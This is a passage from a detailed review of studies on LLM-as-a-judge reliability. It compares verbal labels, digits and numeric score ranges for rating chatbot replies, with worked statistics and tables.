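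Qwen repeated itself less on MT-Bench, where it gave the same verdict in all three runs for 61.3% of pairs. For the other pairs, at most two of the three verdicts matched, so two runs agreed at most 74% of the time on average. Having three options instead of two probably doesn't fully explain the difference, since alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was also lower. Qwen also had to write an explanation before its verdict on MT-Bench, while on SummaC it only had to output a number. Choosing between two conversations may also be harder than checking a summary against its source.

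When judges rated the same summaries from 1 to 5, how well they repeated their own ratings depended on the quality being rated. DeepSeek and Qwen repeated their coherence and consistency ratings well, but all three judges had very low alphas for fluency. Noise may not fully explain the low alphas, since alpha, like the intraclass correlation, is low when the rated items hardly differ.

The existing data may include something close to the missing experiment. SummEval is one of the six datasets in SummaC, so the same judges rated the factual consistency of some of the same summaries both as 0 or 1 and on a scale from 1 to 5. However, the published alpha for SummaC covers all six datasets together.

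Haldar and Hockenmaier also tried to make the SummaC labels steadier. Adding examples to the prompt, asking for step-by-step reasoning, or doing both changed alpha by less than 0.02. Turning off random sampling made each judge repeat its labels, but they concluded that it hurt accuracy, though the loss was small compared with a typical single run. Qwen's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on consistent and inconsistent summaries, fell from 79.4% to 79.2%, and the other two judges lost 0.5 and 0.7 points. Running the judge three times and taking the majority label made a larger difference, raising Qwen's accuracy to 80.6%.

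### Five points against ten

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* tested two numeric scales on the same responses. Twelve judges rated a preferred and a rejected response to each of 5,000 prompts. They gave every response ten ratings at temperature 0.7, using one rating prompt with a 1–5 scale and another with a 1–10 scale. Both rating prompts asked for written feedback before the score.

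The paper measures exact agreement as the share of a judge's ten ratings of a response that match the most common one. This was 70–80% for the steadiest judges, such as Qwen2.5 70B, and 40–50% for the least steady, such as Llama 8B. This share is usually higher than the chance that two of the ratings match. If a response gets seven 4s and three 5s, 70% of its ratings match the most common one, but two ratings picked at random match only 53% of the time. The measure also counts a change from 4 to 5 the same as a change from 1 to 5.

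These ranges don't distinguish between the two scales, so they can't show which one gave steadier ratings. But the paper does compare the scales by how often each judge gave a higher score to the response that GPT-4 preferred. Averaging its results over the twelve judges gives:

| Scale | Preferred response scored higher | Tie | Preferred response scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 34% | 53% | 13% |
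| 1–10 | 43% | 36% | 21% |

The finer scale produced a third fewer ties, but the judges disagreed with GPT-4 on nearly half of the extra decisions. Much of the added detail may have been noise, although some could be real disagreement with GPT-4. Stronger judges seem to have benefited more. For Llama 70B, correct orderings rose by 11 points and wrong ones by 4. For Prometheus-v2 7B, a small model trained specifically for judging, correct orderings rose by 14 points and wrong ones by 16.

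The ten-point prompt, as printed, also contradicts itself. It describes ten levels but limits the answer to an integer from 1 to 5. Judges often gave scores above 8, so they evidently didn't always follow that instruction, but the contradiction could have made their ratings less consistent.

### Verdicts and scores from the same judges

Yagubyan came closer to a like-for-like test by collecting both categorical verdicts and numeric scores on the same answers. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judged two answers to each of 29 questions. At temperature 1, each judge compared each pair of answers 50 times and scored each answer separately 50 times from 1 to 10.

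On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a question differed from the most common one. The median of this flip rate was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but each judge had rates above 20% on eight of the 29 questions. Some of these flips may not be random, because the order of the two answers was shuffled between calls and at least one of the judges tended to favour the first. A single verdict matched the majority of all 50 about 87% of the time. The majority of three calls matched it about 90% of the time, and reaching 95% took eleven calls.

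Yagubyan reports a typical standard deviation of 0.60 points between repeated scores, equivalent to about 7 points on a 0–100 scale. If the scores were whole numbers, some must have differed by at least two points, because scores that only alternate between two neighbouring numbers can't have a standard deviation much above 0.5.

The intraclass correlations were 0.58 and 0.77, which Yagubyan describes as poor to moderate. They were low partly because the answers were generally good, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4, so the judges had little real variation to detect.

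A small change in a score, such as from 9 to 8, can reverse which of two answers wins, just as a flipped verdict does. The average scores of the two answers were only 0.19 points apart for one judge and 0.36 for the other, less than the standard deviation of a single score. Scoring each answer once and picking the higher-scoring one would therefore often give a different winner the next time, or a tie.

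Lowering the temperature to zero made the verdicts much steadier. In ten further calls per question, the flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, repeated comparisons three to five times at temperature zero with 16 judges, including several released in 2026. They disabled caching so that the software couldn't return a stored answer. Average test–retest reliability was 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on JudgeBench, a harder set of 350 items with objectively correct answers.

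By comparison, Qwen 3's alpha on MT-Bench was only 0.563 in Haldar and Hockenmaier's test at temperature 0.6. Temperature probably explains much of the difference, but the two studies also used mostly different models as judges. Norman and colleagues turned off built-in reasoning in the models that had it, which left less text before the verdict that could vary from call to call.

### Rare changes and large ones

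Numeric scores can vary even at temperature zero. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, tested the judge it uses for qualities such as factual correctness and faithfulness to a source. The judge, GPT-4o mini, evaluated 200 examples per task ten times each, with the temperature at zero and a fixed random seed. On a scale of 0 to 1, the standard deviation of an example's ten scores averaged between 0.043 and 0.054, depending on the quality measured.

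The average over all the examples was much steadier than individual ratings, with 95% confidence intervals only 0.009 to 0.021 wide. The benchmark can therefore rank models with clearly different scores, but not always models with neighbouring ranks. When Dalerci and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini with Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral-Large-3, the standard deviation between judges was 0.100 to 0.221, two to four times as large as the variation across repeated calls to one judge.

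MÖVE reports only spread, so its results could come from many small changes or a few large ones. If a bank blocks any reply scoring below 50, small changes would affect only replies near the cut-off, but a large one could block a good reply.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) is unusual in reporting both measures. Two small models rated each response three times with the same rubric. LLaMA-3-8B had an exact consistency of 97.3% and an average standard deviation of 0.277, while Qwen2.5-7B had 92.3% and 0.395. LLaMA looks steadier on both measures, but its rare changes must have been large if exact consistency means that all three ratings were identical. The standard deviation would then average about 10 points over the 2.7% of responses on which LLaMA changed its rating, compared with about 5 points over Qwen's 7.7%. Changes as large as LLaMA's are possible on a 0–100 scale,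 but if the scale was 1–10, its two figures could not both be right.

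## Do words such as "good" and "poor" work better than digits?

When the bank asks for "good" or "poor" instead of a number from 0 to 100, it changes both how many levels the judge can choose from and whether those levels are named with words or digits. If the labels turn out to be steadier, either change could be the reason, and the bank would need a third prompt to separate their effects.

| The judge answers with | Levels | Names of the levels |
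|---|---|---|
| excellent, good, average or poor | 4 | words |
| a whole number from 1 to 4 | 4 | digits |
| a whole number from 0 to 100 | 101 | digits |

Comparing the two four-level prompts tests the effect of using words instead of digits, and comparing the two numeric prompts tests the effect of the number of levels. Researchers have rarely made either comparison, and *Same Judgement, Different Scores* notes that even the design of numeric scales is seldom tested separately. The closest evidence suggests that words alone make little difference, and that defining the boundaries between levels in the prompt matters more.

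### What words might add

Words might work better than digits because they already have an ordinary meaning. A language model's training text includes many reviews and school reports that call something "poor", so the model has some basis for judging how bad a reply must be to count as poor. The digit 2 has no such meaning until the prompt specifies the scale's length and which end is best. If a model interprets "2" slightly differently on each call, a familiar word might reduce the variation.

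But words have connotations that digits lack. People reviewing other people's work often avoid harsh words, and "needs improvement" can be a polite way to say "bad". A model trained on such writing might avoid calling a reply "poor" even if it would give the same reply 20 out of 100.

The labels may also be unevenly spaced in quality. If the bank codes them from 1 to 4, this would distort its average score but not its count of "poor" replies.

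### The JuStRank comparison

In *JuStRank*, an early large comparison of labels and numbers, Gera, Boni and colleagues at IBM Research (2024) had ten language models judge about 32,000 responses, written by 63 AI systems answering the same 500 prompts. Each judge rated every response once from 0 to 100 and once as "very bad", "bad", "mediocre", "good" or "very good". The two judging prompts differed in the number of levels as well as the wording. The number prompt also told the judge not to explain itself first, while the label prompt didn't mention explanations.

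Gera and colleagues turned each judge's ratings into a ranking of the 63 systems, then compared it with the ranking from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two responses is better. The average agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's tau, was 0.75 with numbers and 0.74 with labels. The difference was larger for some judges. Under one method of combining the ratings, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.80 with numbers and 0.72 with labels, while the smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.67 with numbers and 0.72 with labels.

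These results are out of date, since all ten judges date from 2024 or earlier. They also provide little evidence about repeat variance, because each system's rank is based on 500 ratings, and random noise in single ratings mostly averages out.

Unequal gaps between labels don't seem to have affected the rankings much. An average depends on the size of the gaps, while a count of how often one system beats another depends only on the order of the labels. Across all the prompts, the choice between such methods had no significant effect on agreement with the human ranking.

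Labels and numbers differed most clearly in what Gera and colleagues call decisiveness. If people prefer system A's responses to system B's 60% of the time, a decisive judge favours A more often than that, not counting ties in its ratings. The measure is 1 for a judge that matches people and rises as the judge exaggerates their preferences. Labels made eight of the ten judges more decisive. GPT-4o scored 2.15 with numbers and 5.49 with labels, so when people preferred a system 60% of the time, GPT-4o preferred it about 65% of the time with numbers and 74% with labels.

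This may sound as if words helped GPT-4o to see differences more clearly, but rounding could explain most of it. Two responses of similar quality usually get the same label, so they count as a tie and drop out. Responses that differ a lot are more likely to get different labels, and large differences favour the better system more often than small ones do. Let $D$ be the difference between the judge's impressions of A's response and B's. If differences are rarely larger than the width of a label, the chance that two responses get different labels is proportional to $|D|$, and A's share of the comparisons that remain is

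$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(D,0)]}{\mathbb{E}[|D|]}.$$

If $D$ follows a normal distribution and A wins 65% of all comparisons, this share is 73% without any effect from the words. The share observed for GPT-4o is nearly the same, at 74%.

Labels also seem to have made judges treat systems less evenly. Gera and colleagues measured how much a judge overrated some systems and underrated others relative to the human votes, after correcting for decisiveness. This bias was larger with labels for eight of the ten judges, the same for one and smaller for one.

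*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025), a study of LLM judges on questions that divide people, later drew on these prompts to test how sensitive the judges were to prompt style. The styles tested included a verbal scale and a JuStRank-style question about overall quality, but the main experiments used scores from 0 to 10.

### Changing the symbols but not the number of levels

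In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) kept five rating levels throughout and changed only their labels in the prompt.

Their standard prompt described each level from 1 to 5, then asked the judge to write feedback followed by a score. In other versions, they replaced the digits with the letters E to A or the Roman numerals i to v, or kept the digits and listed the levels from 5 down to 1. They set the temperature to zero. For 2,780 responses from the BiGGen Bench dataset, the table gives the share of ratings that differed from those under the standard prompt.

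| Judge | Letters | Roman numerals | Digits, highest level first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20% | 20% | 24% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25% | 29% | 29% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 25% | 22% | 31% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31% | 33% | 46% |

Letters remind people of school grades, while Roman numerals mean the same as ordinary digits. If the association with grades had mattered much, letters should have changed more ratings than Roman numerals did. Letters changed slightly more ratings for three judges and fewer for the other two.

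Li and colleagues didn't run the standard prompt twice, so some of these ratings might have changed even if the symbols had stayed the same, especially since the judges wrote feedback before giving a score. When letters changed a rating, they moved it by only 1.1 to 1.2 levels on average. The overall distribution of scores stayed much the same for every judge except Qwen3-8B, so increases and decreases must have roughly cancelled out. This looks more like borderline ratings moving to an adjacent level than a consistent effect of letters.

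Letters also did not make the ratings clearly more accurate. Li and colleagues had human scores for two datasets, which gave ten combinations of judge and dataset. Letters raised the rank correlation with those scores in five combinations and lowered it in the other five, never by more than 0.025. Listing the highest level first did slightly better, raising the correlation in eight of the ten. Li and colleagues recommend trying letters, Roman numerals or a reversed order, but the evidence for letters is weak.

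Giving the judge a reference answer had a larger effect than changing the rating symbols. When Li and colleagues added one worth 5 points, between 35% and 46% of the BiGGen Bench ratings changed, and agreement with human scores was among the highest they found.

This test used letters and Roman numerals rather than words like "good", so it is only a partial test of verbal labels. The prompts also described every level, so the label itself could add little information. A verbal label might matter more in a prompt like the bank's, which doesn't describe the levels.

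### When models rate themselves

*Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) compares numbers and words more directly. The study examined whether language models can tell when they have made a mistake. Twelve models were given 38 kinds of task and, after each answer, rated themselves from 1 to 10 on seven qualities, including confidence, ability and the effort required. As a check, Bhattacharyya and colleagues replaced the numbers with a verbal scale, and they report that the ratings did not change.

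This suggests that words neither clarified the ratings nor made them more polite. But the models were rating their own performance, and might use words differently when judging someone else's text. The average rating can also stay the same while individual ratings vary more or less between calls, so the result doesn't show whether words reduce repeat variance.

Which quality the models rated mattered more than whether they used words or digits. Bhattacharyya and colleagues scored each quality by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a better rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. The most informative quality, usually effort or ability, scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher than confidence on average.

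### Leniency without polite words

The worry about politeness is easiest to test where people are known to be polite, such as in staff appraisals. In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) asked GPT-5-mini to rate the 2024 performance of each S&P 500 company's chief executive. The model answered with a digit from 1 to 5, which the prompt defined, in order, as "Unsatisfactory", "Needs Improvement", "Meets Expectations", "Exceeds Expectations" and "Outstanding".

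About 60% of the chief executives got a 3, and almost none got a 1. Human managers rate their staff similarly, giving many middle ratings and far more high ones than low ones. Nobody knows how many of these executives really were unsatisfactory, so the ratings could conceivably be fair.

Rilke and Sliwka therefore tried a scale for which the correct distribution was known. They told the model to give a 5 to executives among the best 20% in the index, a 4 to the next 20%, and so on down to a 1 for the worst 20%. It gave a 1 to only 0.2% of them (one person) and a 2 to 3.4%. The average rating rose from 3.41 to 3.57. The new scale had no polite labels, so they can't explain this leniency.

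Rilke and Sliwka suggest that the model learned its leniency from human writing, which tends to be positive about business leaders. The prompt also contained only the executive's name and company, which may have been too little evidence for the model to place someone in the bottom fifth. Rating five executives at once spread the ratings out somewhat, but still only 0.8% got a 1.

The model was less lenient when it had better information. In a second experiment, GPT-5-mini wrote job applications at five levels of quality, and a separate copy rated them without knowing the intended level. On the verbal scale, most applications meant to be in the bottom fifth got a 2 or a 3. On the percentile scale, with five applications rated together, the model put about 20% at each level. Despite this wider spread, the two scales were about equally accurate, with almost the same average distance from the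 intended level. Rating applications in groups of five reduced that distance by about 0.2 levels.

In a third experiment, GPT-5-mini rated workers who had typed out text from hard-to-read images. The prompt included how many of the ten images on one page a worker had got right, along with the average and spread for all workers. On the percentile scale, the ratings were no longer lenient or crowded in the middle, but on the verbal scale, 56.5% were still "Meets Expectations". The model had enough information to rank the workers, but neither the prompt nor the ordinary meaning of the words established how far above average someone had to be to exceed expectations.

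A numeric scale worked very well when the number had a definite meaning. Rilke and Sliwka asked for a rating from 0 to 100 that reflected the percentage of images a worker had got right across all ten pages. The worker's score on the one visible page, together with whether the rating affected the worker's pay, explained 99.4% of the variation in the model's ratings, compared with 27% for human raters given the same information. A page of ten images has only eleven possible scores, so many of the 520 prompts must have been identical, and the model's ratings must have varied very little when a prompt was repeated. A bank chatbot's helpfulness is harder to rate because it can't be counted the way correct images can.

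### How crowding can look like stability

A judge that gives nearly every reply one of two labels will often give a reply the same label twice, even if its labels don't depend on the replies. Suppose two judges each rate the bank's replies twice. Judge C uses all four labels equally often and repeats its label 75% of the time. Judge D ignores the replies and picks labels at random, choosing "good" 90% of the time and "excellent" 10% of the time.

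| | Judge C | Judge D |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 75% | 82% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 25% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.67 | 0 |

By exact agreement, judge D is the steadier of the two, although its labels contain no information about the replies.

The ratings of chief executives are concentrated enough for chance agreement to matter. About 60% of the executives received a 3, the average was 3.41 and very few ratings were low, so most of the rest must have been 4s. The model therefore effectively used only about two levels of the scale. If it had assigned the same set of ratings at random on every run, nearly half the executives would have received the same rating in two runs. If it had used all five levels equally, only a fifth would have.

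Crowding can also hide differences a judge can detect, as with GPT-5's tied scores in Landesberg's test. Radharapu and colleagues gave judges two answers that took opposite sides of a question and treated equal scores as a sign of neutrality. On everyday moral dilemmas, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave both answers the same score out of ten 86% of the time, but it declared a tie only 26% of the time when it compared them directly. Asking for a comparison may have created some of those preferences. But most scores in the study were high, so crowding probably explains some of the tied scores.

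## What changes when only the numerical scale changes?

If the bank decides to ask for numbers, it still has to choose a range. A simple formula converts a score on any range to a common scale from 0 to 100:

$$\text{rescaled score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{score} - \text{minimum}}{\text{maximum} - \text{minimum}}$$

When rescaled to 0–100, a 4 out of 5, an 8 out of 10 and an 80 out of 100 all become 80. Switching between ordinary ranges such as 0–10 and 0–100 has only a small effect on a judge's rescaled scores, but some unusual ranges distort them badly. If the judge formed the same impression of a reply every time and then converted it to the requested units, the range would make no difference beyond rounding.

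### Thirteen ranges for the same answers

In the largest test of score ranges, Kim and colleagues had GPT-5-mini answer 2,284 questions from six benchmarks and then grade its own answers on thirteen ranges. Only the minimum and maximum in the grading prompt changed. The judge gave only a number, with no explanation, and the prompt didn't define any of the scores.

The 14.2% of ratings that moved by more than 10 points were spread unevenly. Adding up the published counts for each range shows that the awkward ranges did much worse than the ordinary ones:

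| Range | Ratings more than 10 points from the 0–5 rating |
|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 9.6% |
| 0 to 50 | 10.0% |
| 0 to 1,000 | 10.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 10.7% |
| −5 to 5 | 11.3% |
| 0 to 1 | 15.6% |
| 3 to 15 | 15.7% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 19.4% |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 24.0% |

The first four ranges gave almost the same result, although 0–1,000 has a hundred times as many steps as 0–10. Much of the 10% disagreement could be ordinary variation between repeated runs, and a one-point change on the 0–5 scale moves the rating by 20% of the range. Using 0–100 as the reference instead of 0–5 reduced the disagreement for the 0.74–1.48 range from 23% to 16%, averaged over the six benchmarks.

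Kim and colleagues also found that the range mattered more for tasks that require judgement. With two writing and chat benchmarks added, an average of 19.9% of ratings moved by more than 10 points on judgement-heavy tasks, compared with 11.8% on tasks with checkable answers. But on Arena-Hard, a judgement-heavy set of difficult user requests, only 9.9% of ratings moved that much, less than on three of the four checkable benchmarks. Arena-Hard answers averaged the equivalent of 97.4 out of 100 on the 0–5 scale, so most may have been too clearly good for the range to matter much.

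*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* found a similar difference between tasks, using only ordinary ranges. Six judges rated the same items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The intraclass correlation between a judge's three sets of ratings averaged 0.958 for moral dilemmas but 0.740 for chatbot answers to open-ended questions. The judges ran at temperature 1 and rated each item once per scale, so repeat variance also affects these figures.

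Changing the range can shift scores substantially without changing how systems rank. When Kim and colleagues had GPT-5-mini grade answers from eight models, the average score on Arena-Hard was 9.8 points lower with a 0.74–1.48 range than with a 0–5 range. Yet the models stayed in the same order on all six ranges tested, even though two of them were only 2 points apart on the 0–5 scale. The range therefore matters less to a bank that compares chatbots by average score than to one that blocks every reply below a fixed score.

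### How a 7 becomes an 80

The worst distortion came from a range that looks only slightly odd. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini gave a score of 7.0 to 58.5% of answers. It probably meant this as a very good score, since it gave most of the same answers the maximum on the 0–5 scale. But the formula converts 7.0 to

$$100 \times \frac{7.0 - 6.2}{7.2 - 6.2} = 80.$$

Kim and colleagues compared this range with several others, this time using the 0–100 ratings as the reference.

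| Range | Most common score | Rescaled | Ratings more than 10 points from the 0–100 rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 to 7.0 | 7.0 | 100 | 16.0% |
| 6.2 to 7.2 | 7.0 | 80 | 81.5% |
| 3.7 to 4.7 | 4.6 | 90 | 59.2% |
| 1.3 to 2.04 | 2.04 | 100 | 12.1% |

The first two ranges are equally wide, and the judge's most common score was 7.0 on both. When the endpoints shifted by 0.2, the share of ratings that moved rose from 16.0% to 81.5%. This is probably because the judge favours 7.0 and kept using it when it was no longer the maximum.

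A maximum with decimals isn't always a problem. On the 1.3–2.04 scale, the judge usually gave the maximum, and when it gave 2.0 instead, the rescaled score was still 95. On the 3.7–4.7 scale, the most common score was 4.6, which isn't round, so a preference for round numbers doesn't explain every result. The judge may sometimes avoid the maximum. This scale also looks less harmful under a stricter test, as only 22.7% of its ratings moved by more than 20 points.

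Narrow ranges magnify small differences. When the range is one point wide, a difference of 0.1 becomes 10 points after rescaling. Keeping the minimum at 0.74 and raising the maximum from 1.48 to 15.74 reduced the share of changed ratings from 16.0% to 9.6%.

An awkward range changes some judges' ratings much more than others'. Kim and colleagues had seventeen models grade the same maths and science answers on 0–5 and on 0.74–1.48. The share of ratings that moved by more than 10 points ranged from 5.3% for Qwen3.7-Plus to 99.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. Larger models generally had a lower share, with 16.7% for GPT-OSS-120B and 51.1% for GPT-OSS-20B. But the share was 94.0% for Llama 3.1 70B, and it was slightly lower for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 than for the 32-billion one.

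A judge can be good at telling right answers from wrong ones and still use the numerical range badly. Given a random correct answer and a random incorrect one, Gemma 3 4B would score the correct one higher 87.5% of the time, counting ties as half. Yet 88.0% of its ratings moved by more than 10 points when the scale changed. Perhaps it sometimes gave a correct answer a 1, as it might on a 0–1 scale, but a 1 on the 0.74–1.48 scale converts to 35 out of 100.

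The language of the grading instructions also affected how many ratings moved. When Kim and colleagues translated the instructions into Korean but left the answers in English, the share of ratings that moved on the 0.74–1.48 range rose from 28.8% to 53.8% for Arena-Hard and from 19.4% to 47.4% for coding answers. On the 0–10 range, the share changed much less, from 6.2% to 5.6% for Arena-Hard and from 8.0% to 10.9% for coding answers.

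### Telling the judge what earns the top score

If the judge doesn't treat 7.2 as the top score, the obvious remedy is to tell it what a 7.2 means. Kim and colleagues tried telling the judge to give the maximum to a fully correct, perfect answer, the minimum to a completely incorrect one, and a score in between to a partly correct one. They also tried listing every permitted score (6.2, 6.3 and so on up to 7.2) without defining any of them. The table shows how many ratings on the 6.2–7.2 scale differed by more than 10 points from the rating on the 0–5 scale.

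| Task | Original prompt | List of permitted scores | Top score defined |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 64.8% | 25.4% | 3.2% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 63.3% | 25.8% | 14.2% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 83.5% | 67.0% | 22.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 93.7% | 81.1% | 28.6% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 92.9% | 83.4% | 54.3% |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 97.1% | 93.7% | 71.6% |

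Defining the top score helped on every task, and always more than listing the scores did. It worked best in mathematics, where it's usually clear whether an answer is fully correct. An open-ended answer can nearly always be improved, so "perfect" is a harder standard to apply. Even with the top score defined, the judge gave the maximum to only 24.2% of Arena-Hard answers. The 0–5 prompt didn't define its top score, so the word "perfect" may have made the judge stricter on the other scale, which could also explain some of the remaining movement.

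For the bank, a definition such as "100 means the reply fully answers the question and the customer needs to do nothing else" would probably work better than "perfect". A sample reply that deserves full marks could also do this, and Li and colleagues recommend including one where possible. But Kim and colleagues tested their instruction only on three awkward ranges, and the benefit could be much smaller on 0–100, where the maximum is already a round number.

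### When zero is in the middle

A scale from −5 to 5 has as many whole numbers as one from 0 to 10, but zero is in the middle instead of at the bottom. If the bank asked for helpfulness from −5 to 5, a judge might give 0 to a useless reply and keep the negative numbers for harmful ones. The useless reply would then score 50 when rescaled to 0–100.

Judges make this kind of mistake when they rate toxicity, meaning how rude, insulting or hateful a text is. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models rate 521 sentences for toxicity and another 501 for sentiment, meaning how positive or negative a text is. Each model used three prompts, from a brief instruction to a detailed guide with examples, and four scales: 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100. This gave 120 combinations of model, prompt and scale for each task. To check the ratings,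 10 people rated each sentiment sentence from 1 to 7 and 15 people rated each toxicity sentence.

On the −3 to 3 scale, the models rated toxicity 0.31 points higher than people did on average, after conversion to the 1–7 scale that people used. On the other three scales, the average bias was only 0.10 to 0.13 points in either direction. A 0 on the −3 to 3 scale corresponds to a 4 on the human scale, which the human raters' instructions defined as "moderately toxic". Vaugrante and Hagendorff think the models probably treated 0 as neutral instead.

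*Change the Number, Change the Answer* found the same problem with other models and a much larger set of texts. Five models rated the toxicity of 5,000 online comments on sixteen scales. On scales centred on zero that allowed decimals, they put 47–52% of the comments in the top third of the scale. Without negative numbers, they put only 12–22% there. The models seem to have read zero as "not toxic", even though the prompt told them to give the lowest score to comments with no toxicity at all.

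Negative numbers also change how people read a scale. The paper cites a 1991 experiment by Schwarz and colleagues, in which people used the lower half of a scale less often when it ran from −5 to 5 instead of 0 to 10. They took −5 to mean the opposite of a quality, not just its absence.

A centred scale suits sentiment, because a film review can be negative or positive, but it doesn't suit toxicity, which can't go below zero. This helps explain why toxicity ratings depended more on the scale. In the same sixteen-scale experiment, changing one feature of the scale moved 29–40% of toxicity ratings into a different third of the scale, compared with 8–10% of sentiment ratings and 13–15% of political-leaning ratings. Toxicity was the only quality tested that runs from none to a lot, so something else about it may also have contributed.

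More detailed instructions can help, depending on what they describe. Judging by the averages Vaugrante and Hagendorff report, the toxicity bias on the centred scale was about 0.42 points with the shortest prompt and about 0.15 with the longest, which explained individual scores and included rated examples. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, a rubric that divided toxicity into parts such as insults and threats made almost no difference to scale sensitivity. Explaining what the numbers mean may therefore help more than explaining toxicity. Starting the scale at zero, as the paper recommends for qualities like toxicity, is a simpler way to avoid the problem.

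### Which ordinary scale comes closest to human ratings?

Even if the bank avoids awkward endpoints and negative numbers, it still has to choose between scales such as 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Two studies compared LLM judges' ratings on such scales with human ratings, and their results seem to conflict on whether finer scales are better.

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* favours 0–5. Twelve graduate students and six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated 150 items on all three scales. The students used each scale in a separate session, about a week or more apart. The intraclass correlation between the students' average rating and the models' average was 0.853 on 0–5, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. The best scale varied by task, with 25 items in each:

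| Task | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | **0.928** |
| Toxicity | **0.862** | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Moral dilemmas | **0.891** | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| News summaries | **0.582** | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness of answers | **0.565** | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Chatbot answers | 0.517 | **0.570** | 0.470 |

The evidence for the 0–5 scale is weaker than it looks. The average gap between the students' and the models' ratings was 11.1% of the range on 0–5 and 12.2% on 0–10, a difference of only 1.1 percentage points. There are no confidence intervals, and rerunning a single judge could change its result by more than the differences between scales. On 0–100, Gemini's agreement with the students was 0.704 at a temperature of 0.7 and 0.784 at a temperature of 1. The main comparison should be more stable because it averages six models, but 25 items per task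 is still very few.

The poor result for 0–10 may also be due more to the students than to the models. Agreement among the six men fell from 0.904 on 0–5 to 0.836 on 0–10, while agreement among the six women hardly changed. Agreement among the models was slightly higher on 0–10 than on the other two scales. A few men who used the 0–10 scale differently could therefore account for much of the drop.

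Vaugrante and Hagendorff, by contrast, found that ratings on finer scales came closer to human ratings. Measured in points on the 1–7 scale, the average error per sentence was 0.44 for the 0–1 and 0–100 scales and 0.55 for the 1–7 and −3 to 3 scales. Even without the −3 to 3 scale, the error for sentiment was higher on the 1–7 scale (0.41) than on the 0–100 scale (0.33).

Rounding can explain nearly all of that difference. The human rating is an average of 10 or 15 people's scores, so it is often a fraction such as 4.6, while the judge has to write a whole number on the 1–7 scale. Suppose the judge's errors before rounding follow a normal distribution with an average size of 0.33, which means a standard deviation of about 0.41. Rounding to the nearest whole number adds a variance of 1/12:

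$$\sqrt{0.41^2 + \tfrac{1}{12}} \approx 0.50.$$

With rounding included, the average error is about 0.41, the same as the observed figure. For toxicity, the same calculation raises the 0–100 error from 0.54 to 0.59, close to the 0.61 observed on the 1–7 scale. The judges were probably no better at assessing the sentences on the finer scale, but could report their assessments more precisely.

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* allowed fractions on every scale, so a rater could give 3.5 out of 5 and lose no detail on the shorter range. It therefore tests the effect of the range but provides little evidence about categories. Its human raters changed scale along with the judges, while Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared every judge with the same 1–7 human ratings. The two results are compatible, since a 0–5 scale can work as well as 0–100 if the judge may use decimals, but restricting the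 judge to whole numbers loses some detail.

*Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Fujinuma, 2025) showed with small models that changing the numbers can matter even when the scale always has five levels. The models rated the coherence of news summaries in whole numbers on four ranges. The table gives the rank correlation between their ratings and human ratings.

| Judge | 0–4 | 1–5 | 2–6 | 3–7 |
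|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.34 |

These differences probably arise because the models favour particular numbers. Rounding can't explain them, since all four ranges have the same number of steps. On the 2–6 range, small Llama models mostly gave a 4, while small Qwen models mostly gave a 2, the lowest score. A judge that gives most summaries the same score can't rank them well, and a number in the middle of one range may be at the bottom of another. Kim and colleagues found a stable ranking of eight systems, but these correlations depend on individual ratings, so errors don't average out. The models are old and small, and stronger ones may be less affected.

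### The choice of model usually matters more

For most ratings, the judge model matters more than which ordinary scale it uses. Vaugrante and Hagendorff changed one part of a judge's design, kept the rest fixed, and measured how far the judge's average bias moved. The figures are in points on the 1–7 scale.

| Change | Sentiment | Toxicity | Toxicity, without the −3 to 3 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
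| Model | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Scale | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

The scale had the largest effect only when the comparison included the centred toxicity scale. All these effects were small on average, but some individual changes were much larger: changing only the scale moved one judge's toxicity bias by 0.93 points.

The scale can also affect which model seems to be the best judge. When rating sentiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked in the top three of ten models for agreement with people on the seven-point scales, but eighth to tenth on 0–100. A bank that picks a judge using one scale and then deploys it with another may not have picked the best model. Many of the models had similar levels of agreement with people on sentiment, though, so a large change in rank can reflect a small change in agreement.

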